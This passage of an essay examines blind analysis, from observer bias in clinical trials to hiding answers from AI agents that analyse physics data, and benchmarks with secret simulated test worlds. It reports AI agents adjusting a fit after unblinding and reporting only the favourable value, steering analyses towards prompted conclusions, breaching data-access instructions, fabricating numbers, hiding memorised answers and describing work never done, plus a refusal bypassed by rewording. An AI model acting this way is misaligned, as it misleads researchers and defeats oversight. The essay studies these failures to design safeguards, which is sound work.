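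*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) combined 16 such trials with 2,854 patients. The assessors rated conditions such as facial wrinkles, panic disorder and Parkinson's disease on numerical scales, mostly with a good deal of personal judgement. Those who knew the treatment reported a larger benefit than those who did not, by 0.23 standard deviations on average (95% range 0.06 to 0.40). They exaggerated the effect by 68%, with a range of 14% to 230%.

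The trials varied widely around this average. In six of the 16, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. The biggest gap was in a trial of two wrinkle treatments, where blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations and the doctors who had given the treatment found 1.57. The blinded assessors worked from photographs while the doctors examined the patients in person, so knowledge of the treatment may not explain the whole gap.

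Hróbjartsson's group found similar effects for other kinds of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that for yes-or-no judgements, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was on average 0.64 times that from blinded assessors. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, where values below 1 favour the treatment, unblinded ones would typically find 0.51. For the time until an event such as a relapse, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) reports an exaggeration of 27%, although in some unusual trials the bias was in the opposite direction.

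Comparisons between trials are less consistent. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) examined 142 meta-analyses in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* and found no evidence that blinding changed the estimated effects on average. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no difference between blinded and unblinded assessors in the estimated harms from medicines (ratio 1.00, 95% range 0.94 to 1.07).

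Trials with and without blinding can differ in many other ways, such as size and the quality of their methods. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also note that researchers use "double-blind" to mean different things, so a comparison may put some trials in the wrong group and obscure a real effect. Having two assessors judge the same patients, one blinded and one not, avoids most of these problems. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of evidence, therefore rates confidence as moderate for within-trial comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes and low for comparisons between trials. But few trials use two sets of assessors, and their organisers may have chosen outcomes they already suspected were open to bias.

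The percentages do not apply to physics. A doctor's hopes can influence the rating of every patient, but detector electronics record a particle's energy regardless of what the physicist hopes. Physicists use their judgement later, when they choose cuts and decide whether to keep looking for errors. The two fields also hide different information, since the medical trials conceal which treatment a patient received and a blind analysis in physics conceals the result.

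The trials do show that what trained professionals know can influence them when a measurement requires judgement. The closest parallel in physics is deciding by eye whether an event is signal or background, and Klein and Roodman have no blind method for that kind of analysis. For an analysis that follows fixed numerical rules, the medical evidence makes bias plausible but gives little indication of its size. Physicists could measure the bias by giving the same data to two groups, one working blind and one able to see the answer, and comparing their results over many analyses.

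### Blind analysis in other fields

*Blind analysis: Hide results to seek the truth* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) describes the method as temporarily removing labels from data and altering values. Saul Perlmutter, a physicist who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize for work on the expansion of the universe, had used it with colleagues since 2003. According to PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*, he and Robert MacCoun, a social psychologist, recommend it for biology, psychology and the social sciences, where unintended bias is a more common problem than fraud.

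The case for blinding may be stronger in these fields than in physics. The red-card study showed that one dataset can allow many defensible analyses, and researchers often lack a precise theory for recognizing an implausible result. Blinding can also take little work. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked trials for other possible causes of a difference between assessors, they blanked out the results in the PDF files so that the two investigators judging the trials would not see them by accident.

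What to hide depends on the bias researchers want to prevent. If a data manager relabels the treated and untreated groups as A and B, the analyst can't tell which result favours the treatment, but can still see whether the groups differ and adjust the analysis until the difference becomes significant. To prevent that, the manager could shuffle the outcomes among the participants. The analyst could then check the distributions and choose how to deal with extreme values, but wouldn't learn whether the groups differ until the manager restored the original order.

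## Can an answer be hidden from an AI system that designs the analysis?

An answer is harder to hide from an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to write and run an analysis over many steps, than from human researchers. Schlamminger could seal a number in an envelope, and the muon g−2 collaboration could keep a clock frequency from its own members. But an agent usually works in the same folders as the data, its training data may include the published answer, and it can repeat a whole analysis within hours.

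*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney et al., 2026) describes Just Furnish Context, a system in which agents do nearly all the work and blinding is part of the procedure. It consists mainly of written instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A physicist writes a short prompt with the goal and the location of the data. The agents choose the cuts, estimate the background, calculate the uncertainties and write the paper, while other agents review each stage. Moreno and colleagues present six such analyses of public data, five from ALEPH, a detector at the LEP collider, and one from CMS. Each took about ten hours.

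### A standing instruction and one human decision

The blinding imitates the practice of large collaborations:

1. An agent writes a strategy that defines the signal region. All agents have a standing instruction never to access the data there until a human has approved the unblinding.
2. The agents build and test the statistical fit on artificial data in which every count equals its expected value.
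3. They run the analysis on a random 10% of the data in the signal region and look for problems, such as a fit that fails.
4. The program stops and presents a summary to a human, who can approve the unblinding, request changes or end the analysis.
5. After approval, the agents run the analysis on all the data and compare the result with the two earlier ones.

The summary includes a checklist with seven points:

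- the background model passes its tests in regions used for checking it
- the agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable
- the expected results make physical sense
- the fit recovers fake signals of known size
- the 10% sample shows no unexpected problems
- the reviewing agents have no unresolved objections
- a draft of the full write-up is ready except for the final results

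BaBar's analysts had to show their colleagues much the same things before they could unblind their results. Here the human can inspect every file but starts from the agents' summary of their own work. The procedure, as Moreno and colleagues describe it, requires human approval to unblind the data but not to change the analysis afterwards.

### Eight of nine published values

The six analyses produced nine numbers that Moreno and colleagues could compare with published ones. The last column gives each difference divided by the combined uncertainty.

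| Quantity | Published | Agents | Difference (sigma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 |
| Z boson width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to quarks (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 |
| Number of neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 |
| Bottom-quark share of those decays | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 |
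| Bottom-quark asymmetry | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 |
| Strong coupling | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 |
| Higgs-to-tau signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 |

Eight of the nine results lie within two standard deviations of the published value. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agents' uncertainties are roughly 3 to 22 times as large as the published ones. Their Z mass, for example, differs from the published value by eight times the published uncertainty and still counts as agreement. Moreno and colleagues warn against treating such results as precise.

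The Z width is the result the agents clearly got wrong. In their write-up, they attribute the error to an imperfect correction for events lost at energies away from the Z peak. They reported the wrong width even though they could look up the published one, which is some evidence that they do not adjust every result until it matches.

### From 0.34 to 1.20

The CMS analysis raises more doubt. It measured the signal strength for Higgs bosons decaying into two taus, which are heavier relatives of the muon. Signal strength is the measured rate of these decays divided by the rate the Standard Model predicts, so 1 means the prediction is right and 0 means there are no such decays. The first unblinded fit gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then changed how it treated one background, and the signal strength became 1.20 ± 1.13.

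The background came from pairs of top quarks, which can also produce a muon and a tau. In the first fit, the agent had let the size of this background vary by 35% around the simulated value, a figure that Moreno and colleagues call arbitrary. The agent then replaced this allowance with a measurement from a control region, made up of events with a jet from a bottom quark. Top quarks usually produce such jets, and the signal selection rejects events that contain them. The new fit put the top-quark background at 65% of the simulated amount, with an uncertainty of 8 percentage points. With less background to subtract, the fit attributed more of the remaining events to the Higgs boson.

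The correction was probably sound. A measurement is better than an arbitrary guess, and this one came from events outside the signal region. According to Moreno and colleagues, the agent had performed the measurement but had not at first connected it to the fit. The agent also had little reason to rescue the first result, which was only about half a standard deviation below 1.

On the other hand, the agent made the change after seeing the answer, and the change moved the answer towards the expected value. If the first fit had given 1.0, the agent might never have returned to the top-quark background, which is how stopping bias works. The arbitrary 35% had already passed the reviewing agents and a checklist that includes the stability of the fit.

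The result also moved more than expected. When a fit gains information about the same data, its result typically moves by about the square root of the drop in squared uncertainty, which here is √(1.20² − 1.13²), or 0.4. The result moved by 0.86, and chance would produce a move that large about once in 30 times. The rule is only approximate for this fit, but the size of the move is a reason to ask whether anything else changed.

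Moreno and colleagues disclose both values. The agents give only the second in their letter about the measurement, where they write that it "lands directly on" the published CMS result. A second program reproduced the fit almost exactly, but it used the same statistical model, so it could confirm the calculation but not the decision to change the background.

The correction was probably right, but 0.34 ± 1.20 is the blind result, and 1.20 ± 1.13 is a corrected one. A reader who wanted to know how far to trust the correction would need a record of:

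- whether the strategy, written before unblinding, said that the control region would enter the fit
- when the agent made the control-region measurement
- the signal strength in the 10% sample
- every fit after unblinding, including those the agent discarded, and the reason for each
- any messages from humans after the approval

If the strategy already included the control region, the agent had not followed its own plan and should have corrected the mistake whatever the first result was. If it tried several treatments of the background after seeing 0.34 and kept the one that gave 1.20, the correction would deserve little trust.

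The 10% sample may have revealed more than intended. The final result has a statistical uncertainty of 0.23 and a systematic uncertainty of 1.10, and the sample shares nearly all the systematic errors of the full data. The results from the sample and the full data should therefore differ by only about 0.23 × √9, or 0.7, so an agent that had seen the sample result could have made a fair guess at the final one.

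Just Furnish Context keeps a log to which agents can only add entries, and Moreno and colleagues have published the code and its history, so others can check some of these points. But the agents write the log themselves, so a program that automatically recorded every fit would be more reliable.

Agents also allow a test that would be difficult with people, because each agent in the system starts with no memory of earlier agents' work and receives only the files it needs. A collaboration could give a new agent the files from before the unblinding and ask it to look for faults in the background estimate. If it found the same fault without having seen 0.34, that would be good evidence that the correction did not depend on the result.

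### Do agents work towards an expected answer?

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents favour a result they expect or have been asked for. The researchers gave agents the same data and question but varied the prompt.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, and others openly encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the encouraging prompts than with the skeptical ones, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a comparatively modest difference.

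A second AI checked every analysis for clear errors. It rejected more than half of the analyses in which the agent sought confirmation, and about 22% of the others. The prompts still shifted the conclusions of the analyses that passed.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to sway an AI agent's analysis. They told some agents that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others that it does not, then asked all of them to analyse the same survey data rigorously, without requesting a particular result. In each of ten rounds, each agent fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results. It then chose one of its 100 models to report.

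The agents' conclusions tended to match the beliefs they had been given. The gap between the two groups' conclusions was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, about 40% of the gap remained. Reviewers had trouble seeing anything wrong with the analyses. Across four such questions, 86% of the reported analyses passed an AI review, and in a sample of 40, 31 were accepted by most of the human experts who judged them.

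The most useful finding for blinding is that the two groups produced nearly identical results in the first round, before the agents had seen any estimates. The gap appeared as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it widened when they chose which model to report. Agents that had to settle on a method before seeing an estimate would therefore probably have differed much less. Repeating the experiment with the estimates hidden would test this.

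Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question with newer AI models and got a different result. A stated belief against immigration changed the methods agents used but not their overall estimates or conclusions. The results may differ because Miao's team looked at the one statistical model each agent selected out of 100, while Alizadeh's team counted all the models the agents ran, so selection had less influence.

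Alizadeh and colleagues tested two AI agents with and without an explicit instruction to seek supporting results. The instruction had little effect on OpenAI's Codex, but Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 10% of its runs without it and 90% with it, although its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had left out the rule for how many estimates must point the same way to count as support. Hiding the estimates while an agent chooses its method would not prevent this, because the agent can still choose how to interpret them after unblinding. It also has to set the rule for drawing a conclusion in advance, as particle physicists do with their 3-sigma and 5-sigma conventions.

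The same behaviour appears outside experiments. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. In some sessions, it recommended dubious steps such as removing data from unfavourable days. The paper cites work by Asher and colleagues in which agents refused to manipulate an analysis until the user reworded the request, for example by asking whether there were valid reasons to drop a date.

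All these analyses concern people's behaviour, opinions or health, where many methods are defensible. Analysts of collider data usually have less freedom, so the effects there may be smaller.

### An agent that can open the data file

In Just Furnish Context, the agents have the location of the full data and are instructed not to read the signal region. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long text. For instance, an agent may keep using fixed font sizes in its plots even when instructed not to.

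*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that four programming agents followed a file of written rules in 80% to 90% of steps, depending on the condition and the stage of the task. Those were programming rules, and an agent may follow a ban on reading data more reliably. But a single breach can reveal the answer. An agent with a 99% chance of obeying the ban at each of 100 steps would have only a 37% chance of completing the analysis without a breach.

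Human collaborations often rely on instructions as well. BaBar's analysts hid the signal region with a temporary cut that they could have removed themselves. Agents are easier to check than people, because a computer can record every command they run and the collaboration can search that record for reads of forbidden data.

With a technical barrier, blinding would not depend on the agents' obedience. A data manager could keep the signal region on a computer that the agents cannot reach, draw the 10% sample for them, and release the rest only after the human approves. With public data, the manager would also have to cut off or filter the agents' internet access, because anyone can download the CMS collisions. *Analysis of Higgs boson decays to two tau leptons* (Wunsch, 2019) provides a worked example of the same Higgs decay on CERN's public data site. Agents without internet access could still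 read a fixed collection of papers chosen by the manager.

### Selections that learn from the signal region

Some searches cannot hide the signal region from the software, because the software learns its cuts from the data in that region. This happens when physicists don't know what a new particle would look like and so cannot simulate it. In a method called classification without labels, they train a program to tell events in a possible signal region from events in the sidebands. If the background is alike in both places, the only real difference is the signal, and the program learns to recognise it. Moreno and colleagues note that AI agents in an experiment by Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025) arrived at this kind of method without instructions to use it.

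The program may also learn accidental differences. Suppose there are 1,000 background events in the signal region, 1,000 in the sidebands and no signal. The physicists want to keep the 1% of events that look most like signal, so they expect 10 from each place. A flexible program can memorise the events it was trained on. If it then scores those same events, all 20 that it keeps might come from the signal region, which would look like a discovery.

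To avoid this, physicists divide the events at random into, for example, five parts. They train the program on four parts and use it to score only the fifth, then repeat this with a newly trained program until they have scored all five, so no program scores an event it was trained on. The accidental features of the 800 training events in the signal region do not recur in the other 200, so each program keeps about two background events there, or ten across all five parts. A real signal would appear in all five parts, so the programs would keep it.

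This barrier works whatever result the analyst hopes for, but it protects only the training. An agent that sees the final count can change the program's inputs and train all five versions again, and after several attempts it will have tuned the inputs to the whole dataset. So the count has to stay hidden until the agent has fixed the training procedure, including how it chooses the program's settings.

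### An agent that already knows the answer

The prompt for the Higgs-to-tau analysis named two CMS papers on the same decay. Just Furnish Context requires agents to examine two or three published analyses before planning their own. The agents working on ALEPH data could also search hundreds of the collaboration's documents. The agents needed this material to learn how the detector behaves, but it also contains the answers.

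In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to reproduce a published simulation study of Higgs bosons at a proposed Chinese collider. The agent had to read the published paper to reconstruct the method, but they instructed it not to use the paper's numerical results as targets. Nothing else prevented it from doing so, and they call their own study "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded".

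The agent's results matched all four published values to within about 2%. A correct reproduction would produce this agreement, but so would an agent that steered its analysis towards the published numbers. Steering is less likely because Gao and colleagues fixed the definitions, the selection and the random seeds before the formal comparison, and changed nothing afterwards to improve the agreement. However, the final sample reused the seeds from the development stage, so it was not a fresh test.

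They could have gone further by deleting the results from the agent's copy of the paper, but that would not have removed anything the model had learned in training. In trial runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents reported the published red-card findings from memory without analysing the data.

One way around this is to ask a question that nobody has answered. One of the ALEPH analyses measured a pattern of radiation inside jets that, as far as Moreno and colleagues know, nobody had measured in electron–positron collisions. The agents found 9% to 18% more radiation than modern simulations predict, so they did not simply reproduce the expected value. However, their result can't be checked against an earlier measurement. Testers can avoid that problem by using simulated data and keeping the true answer secret, as in *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026).

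When a real measurement has a known answer, a hidden offset protects the analysis better than trying to keep the agent ignorant of that answer. An agent in the position of the muon g−2 physicists would know the published value but could not tell whether a correction brought its own result closer to that value. The offset would also expose copying. If the published value were 1.0 and a data manager secretly shifted the data so that a correct analysis gave 1.7, an agent that reported 1.0 from memory would be caught.

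But agents that design the whole analysis may undo such a shift by accident. An altered energy scale looks like a faulty calibration, and an agent might use the known mass of the Z boson to "repair" it. The manager would have to tell the agents that the data contain a secret shift, and choose a shift that they cannot work out from well-known particles.

### An analysis that costs $1.68

Each analysis in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a researcher who wanted a particular result could buy 20 for about $34. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a false effect, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but the researcher could easily buy more.

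Blinding each analysis does not solve this, because even if all 20 agents honestly settled their methods while blind, the researcher could then open all 20 results and publish the most attractive one. Human collaborations have had less reason to guard against this kind of selection, because a single analysis can take a physicist years.

An instruction to run the analysis once and report everything depends on the honesty of the person giving it. The human approval in Just Furnish Context is a stronger check only if whoever approves a run knows about all the others. A better barrier would be a data manager who registers each analysis before it starts, opens one result for each registration, and publishes the number of registrations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that a registration should fix for experiments on agents. Most apply here too: the model and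 its version, the prompt wording, the rules for discarding runs, and the method for combining runs.

Nobody can control access to public data in this way, since a researcher can run the analysis privately and register it afterwards. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) propose instead that researchers who use a language model to produce or label data register their study for the next model to be released, because they cannot have tuned their prompts on a model that does not yet exist. This only partly protects an analysis of old data, since a method tuned on today's model may give much the same result on the next one.

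Because AI agents can repeat an analysis many times with little effort, they can also help readers detect a selected result. Miao and colleagues propose having agents carry out many plausible analyses of the same data and calculating the m-value, the share that give a result at least as extreme as the published one. If 30 out of 1,000 analyses do, the m-value is 0.03. In the study of human researchers and immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had picked their analyses at random from the same range. A low m-value shows that an analysis is unusual, but it may be unusual because the researcher noticed a problem that most of the agents missed.

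## Can secret test data show whether an AI-designed analysis is sound?

Blinding can keep an AI agent from steering an analysis towards a favoured answer, but it cannot show that the agent's method gives the right one. Real data cannot show this either, because nobody knows the true value. *HEP-Ex-Bench*, published in November 2026 by Andrzej Novák and colleagues, therefore tests agents' analyses on "sealed worlds", which are simulated collision datasets whose true answers the researchers chose and kept secret. LIGO's secret team did something similar with its fake merger, but a sealed-world test runs the same finished program on many datasets, each with a different answer.

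### One public world and many sealed ones

The test has four steps:

1. The agent receives a task, one public simulated dataset and a standard simulation of the signal and background. It has up to 7.5 hours to write a program that carries out the whole analysis, and it may search the web for published methods.
2. The evaluators freeze the program, so that the agent can no longer change it.
3. They run it without internet access on between 10 and 40 sealed worlds, depending on the task.
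4. They compare each result with the true value, and with the result of a reference analysis that experts built from published CMS methods.

The sealed worlds differ in the quantity that the agent has to measure. In one task, the Higgs boson's mass and how often it appears vary between worlds, and some worlds contain no Higgs bosons. The simulated detector varies too. In some worlds it measures momenta slightly too high or too low, adds random error to them, or misses more particles than the standard simulation predicts. A good program finds these faults in each new dataset, for example by checking whether Z bosons appear at their known mass, and corrects for them.

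Suppose an AI agent remembers that the Higgs boson has a mass of 125 GeV and writes a program that always reports 125 ± 0.2 GeV. This answer would look excellent on a secret test dataset simulated with a true mass of 125 GeV, but if the true mass were 115 GeV, it would be wrong by 50 times its stated uncertainty. Evaluators therefore need many datasets with different true masses to distinguish a program that measures the mass from one that always reports the remembered value.

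Secret tests also need many worlds to distinguish a sound analysis from a lucky one. Novák and colleagues compared several kinds of flawed analysis with a sound one in a simplified simulation. When they scored the analyses on a single world, a flawed one beat the sound one up to 35% of the time. This fell to about 3% or less with ten worlds and to under 0.5% with twenty.

### A penalty for misjudged uncertainties

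For each world, the evaluators calculate a penalty from the result and its stated uncertainty:

penalty = ln(*s* / *s*_ref) + (*z*² − 1) / 2

Here *s* is the program's stated uncertainty and *s*_ref is the uncertainty of the expert reference. The pull, *z*, is the difference between the result and the true value, divided by *s*. The first term favours precise results, and the second penalises results that lie further from the true value than expected from their stated uncertainty.

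If the program states the same uncertainty as the reference, the first term is zero. A pull of 1 then gives a penalty of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, a pull of 2 gives (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and a pull of 3 gives (9 − 1)/2 = 4. The penalty has no upper limit. The program that reports 125 GeV in a world with a mass of 115 GeV has a pull of 50 and a penalty of about 1,250.

A program cannot improve its average penalty by misstating its uncertainty. The table shows the average penalty for three claimed uncertainties when a program's results typically miss the true mass by 0.2 GeV, as the reference's do.

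| Stated uncertainty (GeV) | Typical pull | Precision term | Pull term | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 3 | −1.10 | 4.00 | 2.90 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.10 | −0.44 | 0.65 |

The penalty is lowest when the program reports its precision accurately. The penalty for overstating precision by a factor of three is more than four times the penalty for understating it by the same factor.

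A small bias in the same direction in every world is harder to detect, because in any one world it looks like chance. The evaluators combine the errors from all *N* worlds into a single pull, *z*\*, and add (*z*\*² − 1)/(2*N*) to the average penalty. Random errors mostly cancel when combined, but a common bias does not, so it makes *z*\* grow with the square root of *N*.

If a program's results are too high by half their uncertainty in each of 40 worlds, the bias adds about 0.125 to the average penalty for individual worlds. When the 40 results are combined, the bias is 0.5 × √40, or about 3.2, times the combined uncertainty, and the extra term adds another 0.125. The extra term doubles the penalty for a shared bias but adds nothing on average for an unbiased program with accurate uncertainties.

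The evaluators convert the total penalty into a score, e^(−2 × penalty), and express it as a percentage of the reference's score. The bias in this example would reduce the score to about 61%, compared with 78% without the extra term. For a program with accurate uncertainties, a score of 50% means it did about as well as the reference would have with half the data.

The total also includes smaller penalties for faults that a reviewer might look for, such as a statistical model that fits the data poorly, a report that doesn't match the program's fit, missing systematic uncertainties and slow code.

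### How well did the agents do?

Novák's team set four tasks. Two were measurements, one of the Higgs boson's mass and rate and the other of its width, which is related to how quickly it decays. The other two were calibrations, one for electrons and muons and one for jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. For each task, the team ran eleven models three times with each of three prompts, which gave increasing amounts of guidance, for a total of 99 sessions.

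Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert reference's score across the four tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 38% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) averaged more than 10%.

On three of the tasks, no session matched the reference. On the jet calibration, six sessions beat it, all of them by Gemini 4 Argon. Their corrections to the jet energies were about as close to the truth as the experts' were, but their stated uncertainties were about half as large. The experts had allowed for differences between simulated and real jets that the sealed worlds did not contain. That allowance lowered the experts' score here but might be justified with real data, so these results do not show that the agents would calibrate real jets better.

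The same model often produced both good and poor analyses. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49%, but three sessions with the same prompt and settings ranged from 8% to 89%, its best score. A physicist who ran the agent once would have had little idea whether its analysis was good or poor.

Neither more guidance nor more computing reliably raised scores. The five leading models scored no higher with a detailed expert plan than with a prompt that only explained the physics. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% or less at the lowest reasoning effort setting. It averaged 36%, 49% and 38% at the medium, high and maximum settings, but these averages are too close to rank with only three sessions per setting.

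Agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. They often reported uncertainties as small as the experts', but their results were less often as close to the true value as those uncertainties implied. With real data, the true value is unknown, so a reader would see only the small uncertainty and might trust the result too much.

Physicists can recognise some bad analyses without knowing the true value. On the Higgs mass task, low-scoring programs often produced a statistical model that visibly failed to fit the data. Physicists can check the fit on real data before unblinding, but this does not catch every wrong answer.

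### Programs built to fail

To test whether the scores could be trusted, Novák and colleagues submitted nine deliberately flawed analyses, most of them copies of the expert reference with one change. They also wrote ten hostile programs to test whether the system kept the sealed worlds isolated. These programs tried, for example, to read the secret answers or connect to the internet. The table gives scores for the flawed analyses on the Higgs mass task.

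| Deliberate flaw | Score relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| States uncertainties three times too large | 88% |
| Ignores part of the data | 76% |
| States uncertainties that are too small | 34% |
| Skips the calibration of electrons and muons | 4% |
| Crashes on more than half of the worlds | 1% |
| Reports a remembered value | Less than 1% |
| Reports a constant | Less than 1% |

The flaws that would do the most damage to a real measurement have the lowest scores. The 88% score is surprisingly high, since the penalty formula would reduce the score to about 27% if an analysis tripled its uncertainties. This is probably because the evaluators calculate results on this task from the program's statistical model rather than from the numbers in its report, so an exaggeration that appears only in the report would lower the score only slightly.

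A high score does not guarantee honest work either. On the electron and muon calibration, a submission with fabricated test particles reached 69%, higher than any model's average over the four tasks. The score for this task averages four groups of corrections, so an analysis can get one group completely wrong and lose only about a quarter of its score. The separate results are more informative. When a submission relabeled a fifth of the particles that had failed an identification test as passing, only the manipulated corrections had large pulls.

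### Tests against a published or hidden answer

Other tests of AI agents in particle physics use a single correct answer for each task. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) has ten tasks based on four published CMS searches. The agents had to simulate the signal of a hypothetical particle, apply the published cuts and predict how many signal events would remain. A prediction passed if it was at least as close to the published numbers as the worst prediction by a physicist working with an agent. No agent passed reliably. Many got the shape of the distribution roughly right but the total number of events wrong.

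An agent can also get the right answer by copying it, because the numbers are in the published papers or their supplementary data. Faroughy and colleagues therefore had another AI model inspect the agents' files and the record of their actions. In 6% of 364 runs, it flagged the agent's results as fabricated, for instance because the agent had written invented numbers into the program.

Such an inspection may miss an answer the agent has memorised. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes agents that tried to rediscover published findings about how parts of a neural network work. When the researchers asked the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, about one of these networks without letting it run experiments, it could list the exact components from the published study. It had not mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the problem.

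*HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents' results with a reference calculation that the agents cannot see. In its main task, an agent has to work out which versions of a hypothetical particle a detector near the LHC could find. Four AI systems each attempted the task five times with ordinary programming tools and five times with additional physics tools. With the ordinary tools, 3 of the 20 attempts reached the passing score, and with the physics tools all 20 did.

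Repeated attempts show how reliable an agent is, which the single runs on real data in *Just Furnish Context* could not. But every attempt at this task has the same correct answer, so the test does not show whether the program would still work if the answer changed. The researchers also developed both the physics tools and the reference calculation. If both contain the same mistaken assumption, agents that use the tools will agree with the reference and be wrong. Neither this test nor *Collider-Bench* scores the agents' stated uncertainties, although Menzo and colleagues mention doing so as an alternative.

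The closest precedent for the sealed worlds is a competition for people who design machine-learning methods, described in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024). Contestants wrote programs to measure the rate of Higgs bosons decaying into two taus. Each program had to give a range that would contain the true rate 68% of the time. The organisers varied the true rate between 0.1 and 3 times the Standard Model's prediction, and distorted the simulated data in six ways by secret amounts. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final round used 1,000 true rates with 100 datasets for each.

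Narrower ranges scored better, but only if they contained the truth about as often as they should. The organisers multiplied the average width of a program's ranges by a penalty factor. This factor was about 15 if the ranges contained the truth in only 50 of 100 datasets, and about 8 if they were too cautious by the same margin and contained it in about 87. The organisers penalised understated uncertainty more heavily because physicists consider it more harmful than overstated uncertainty.

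The competition covered only the last step of an analysis, because contestants received a table of 28 quantities that the organisers had already calculated for each collision. They also had the script that produced the six distortions, so they could train their programs on the same kinds of error that the test contained. Agents in the sealed-world test have to build the whole analysis, and Novák's team withholds the formulas for the detector's faults from them.

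Contestants also exploited the rules. They knew that the true rate could not exceed 3, so they narrowed their ranges by cutting them off at that value. In a real measurement, nobody knows such a limit. Sealed worlds could have a similar weakness, because two of the prompts for the Higgs mass task state that the mass lies between 100 and 200 GeV. Knowing this helps very little, however, because the range is much wider than the measurement's uncertainty.

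### Errors that the simulation does not contain

Benato and colleagues acknowledge that their competition tests only "known unknowns", meaning errors whose form the organisers have already worked out. Sealed worlds have the same limit. For example, no physicist would have thought to simulate OPERA's loose connector before somebody found it. Novák's team also used largely the same software to make the sealed worlds and the simulation they gave the agents, so if the software models a background wrongly, the error appears in both. An analysis could then recover the true value in every sealed world and still be wrong on real collisions.

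Novák and colleagues suggest building future worlds with different collision simulators, so that agents cannot rely on one description of the physics. An experiment outside particle physics indicates how much this could matter. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) asked agents to measure how well a material conducts and stores heat. The agents could design up to four heating experiments and fit the results with a simulator. In some tasks the simulator left out a real effect, such as a glued joint inside the sample that slowed the flow of heat.

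For each property, agents had to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. When the simulator was missing some physics, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value only 62% of the time, and the open-weight models' ranges did so between 20% and 38% of the time. GPT-6 Astra reached 94% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99%. Most models did well when the simulator was adequate, so the failures came mainly from relying on a wrong simulator.

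The agents could fit the data well and still get the material's properties wrong. In one example, the simulator matched the measured temperatures almost perfectly but gave a conductivity that was 12% too low. In every task with missing physics, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the result of a new heating experiment, even though its estimates of the material's properties were typically off by about 17%. The errors in those estimates had compensated for the missing effect.

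GPT-6 Astra's estimates were typically off by only 0.2%. It often chose gentle heating, for which the faulty simulator was still accurate. That choice helped even when the agent had not identified what the simulator was missing. LHC physicists cannot redesign their collisions so easily, but they can look for data where a doubtful assumption matters less.

Weston and colleagues still had to decide which effects to leave out, and their "real" samples were also simulated. Their test can therefore show whether an agent notices that a simulator is wrong, but not whether it would notice a fault nobody has imagined.

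A sealed-world score is also weak evidence that the paper an agent writes afterwards is accurate. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers to research by scientists at US national laboratories. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Novák's team checks whether the reported result matches the program's own fit, but a paper contains many other claims.

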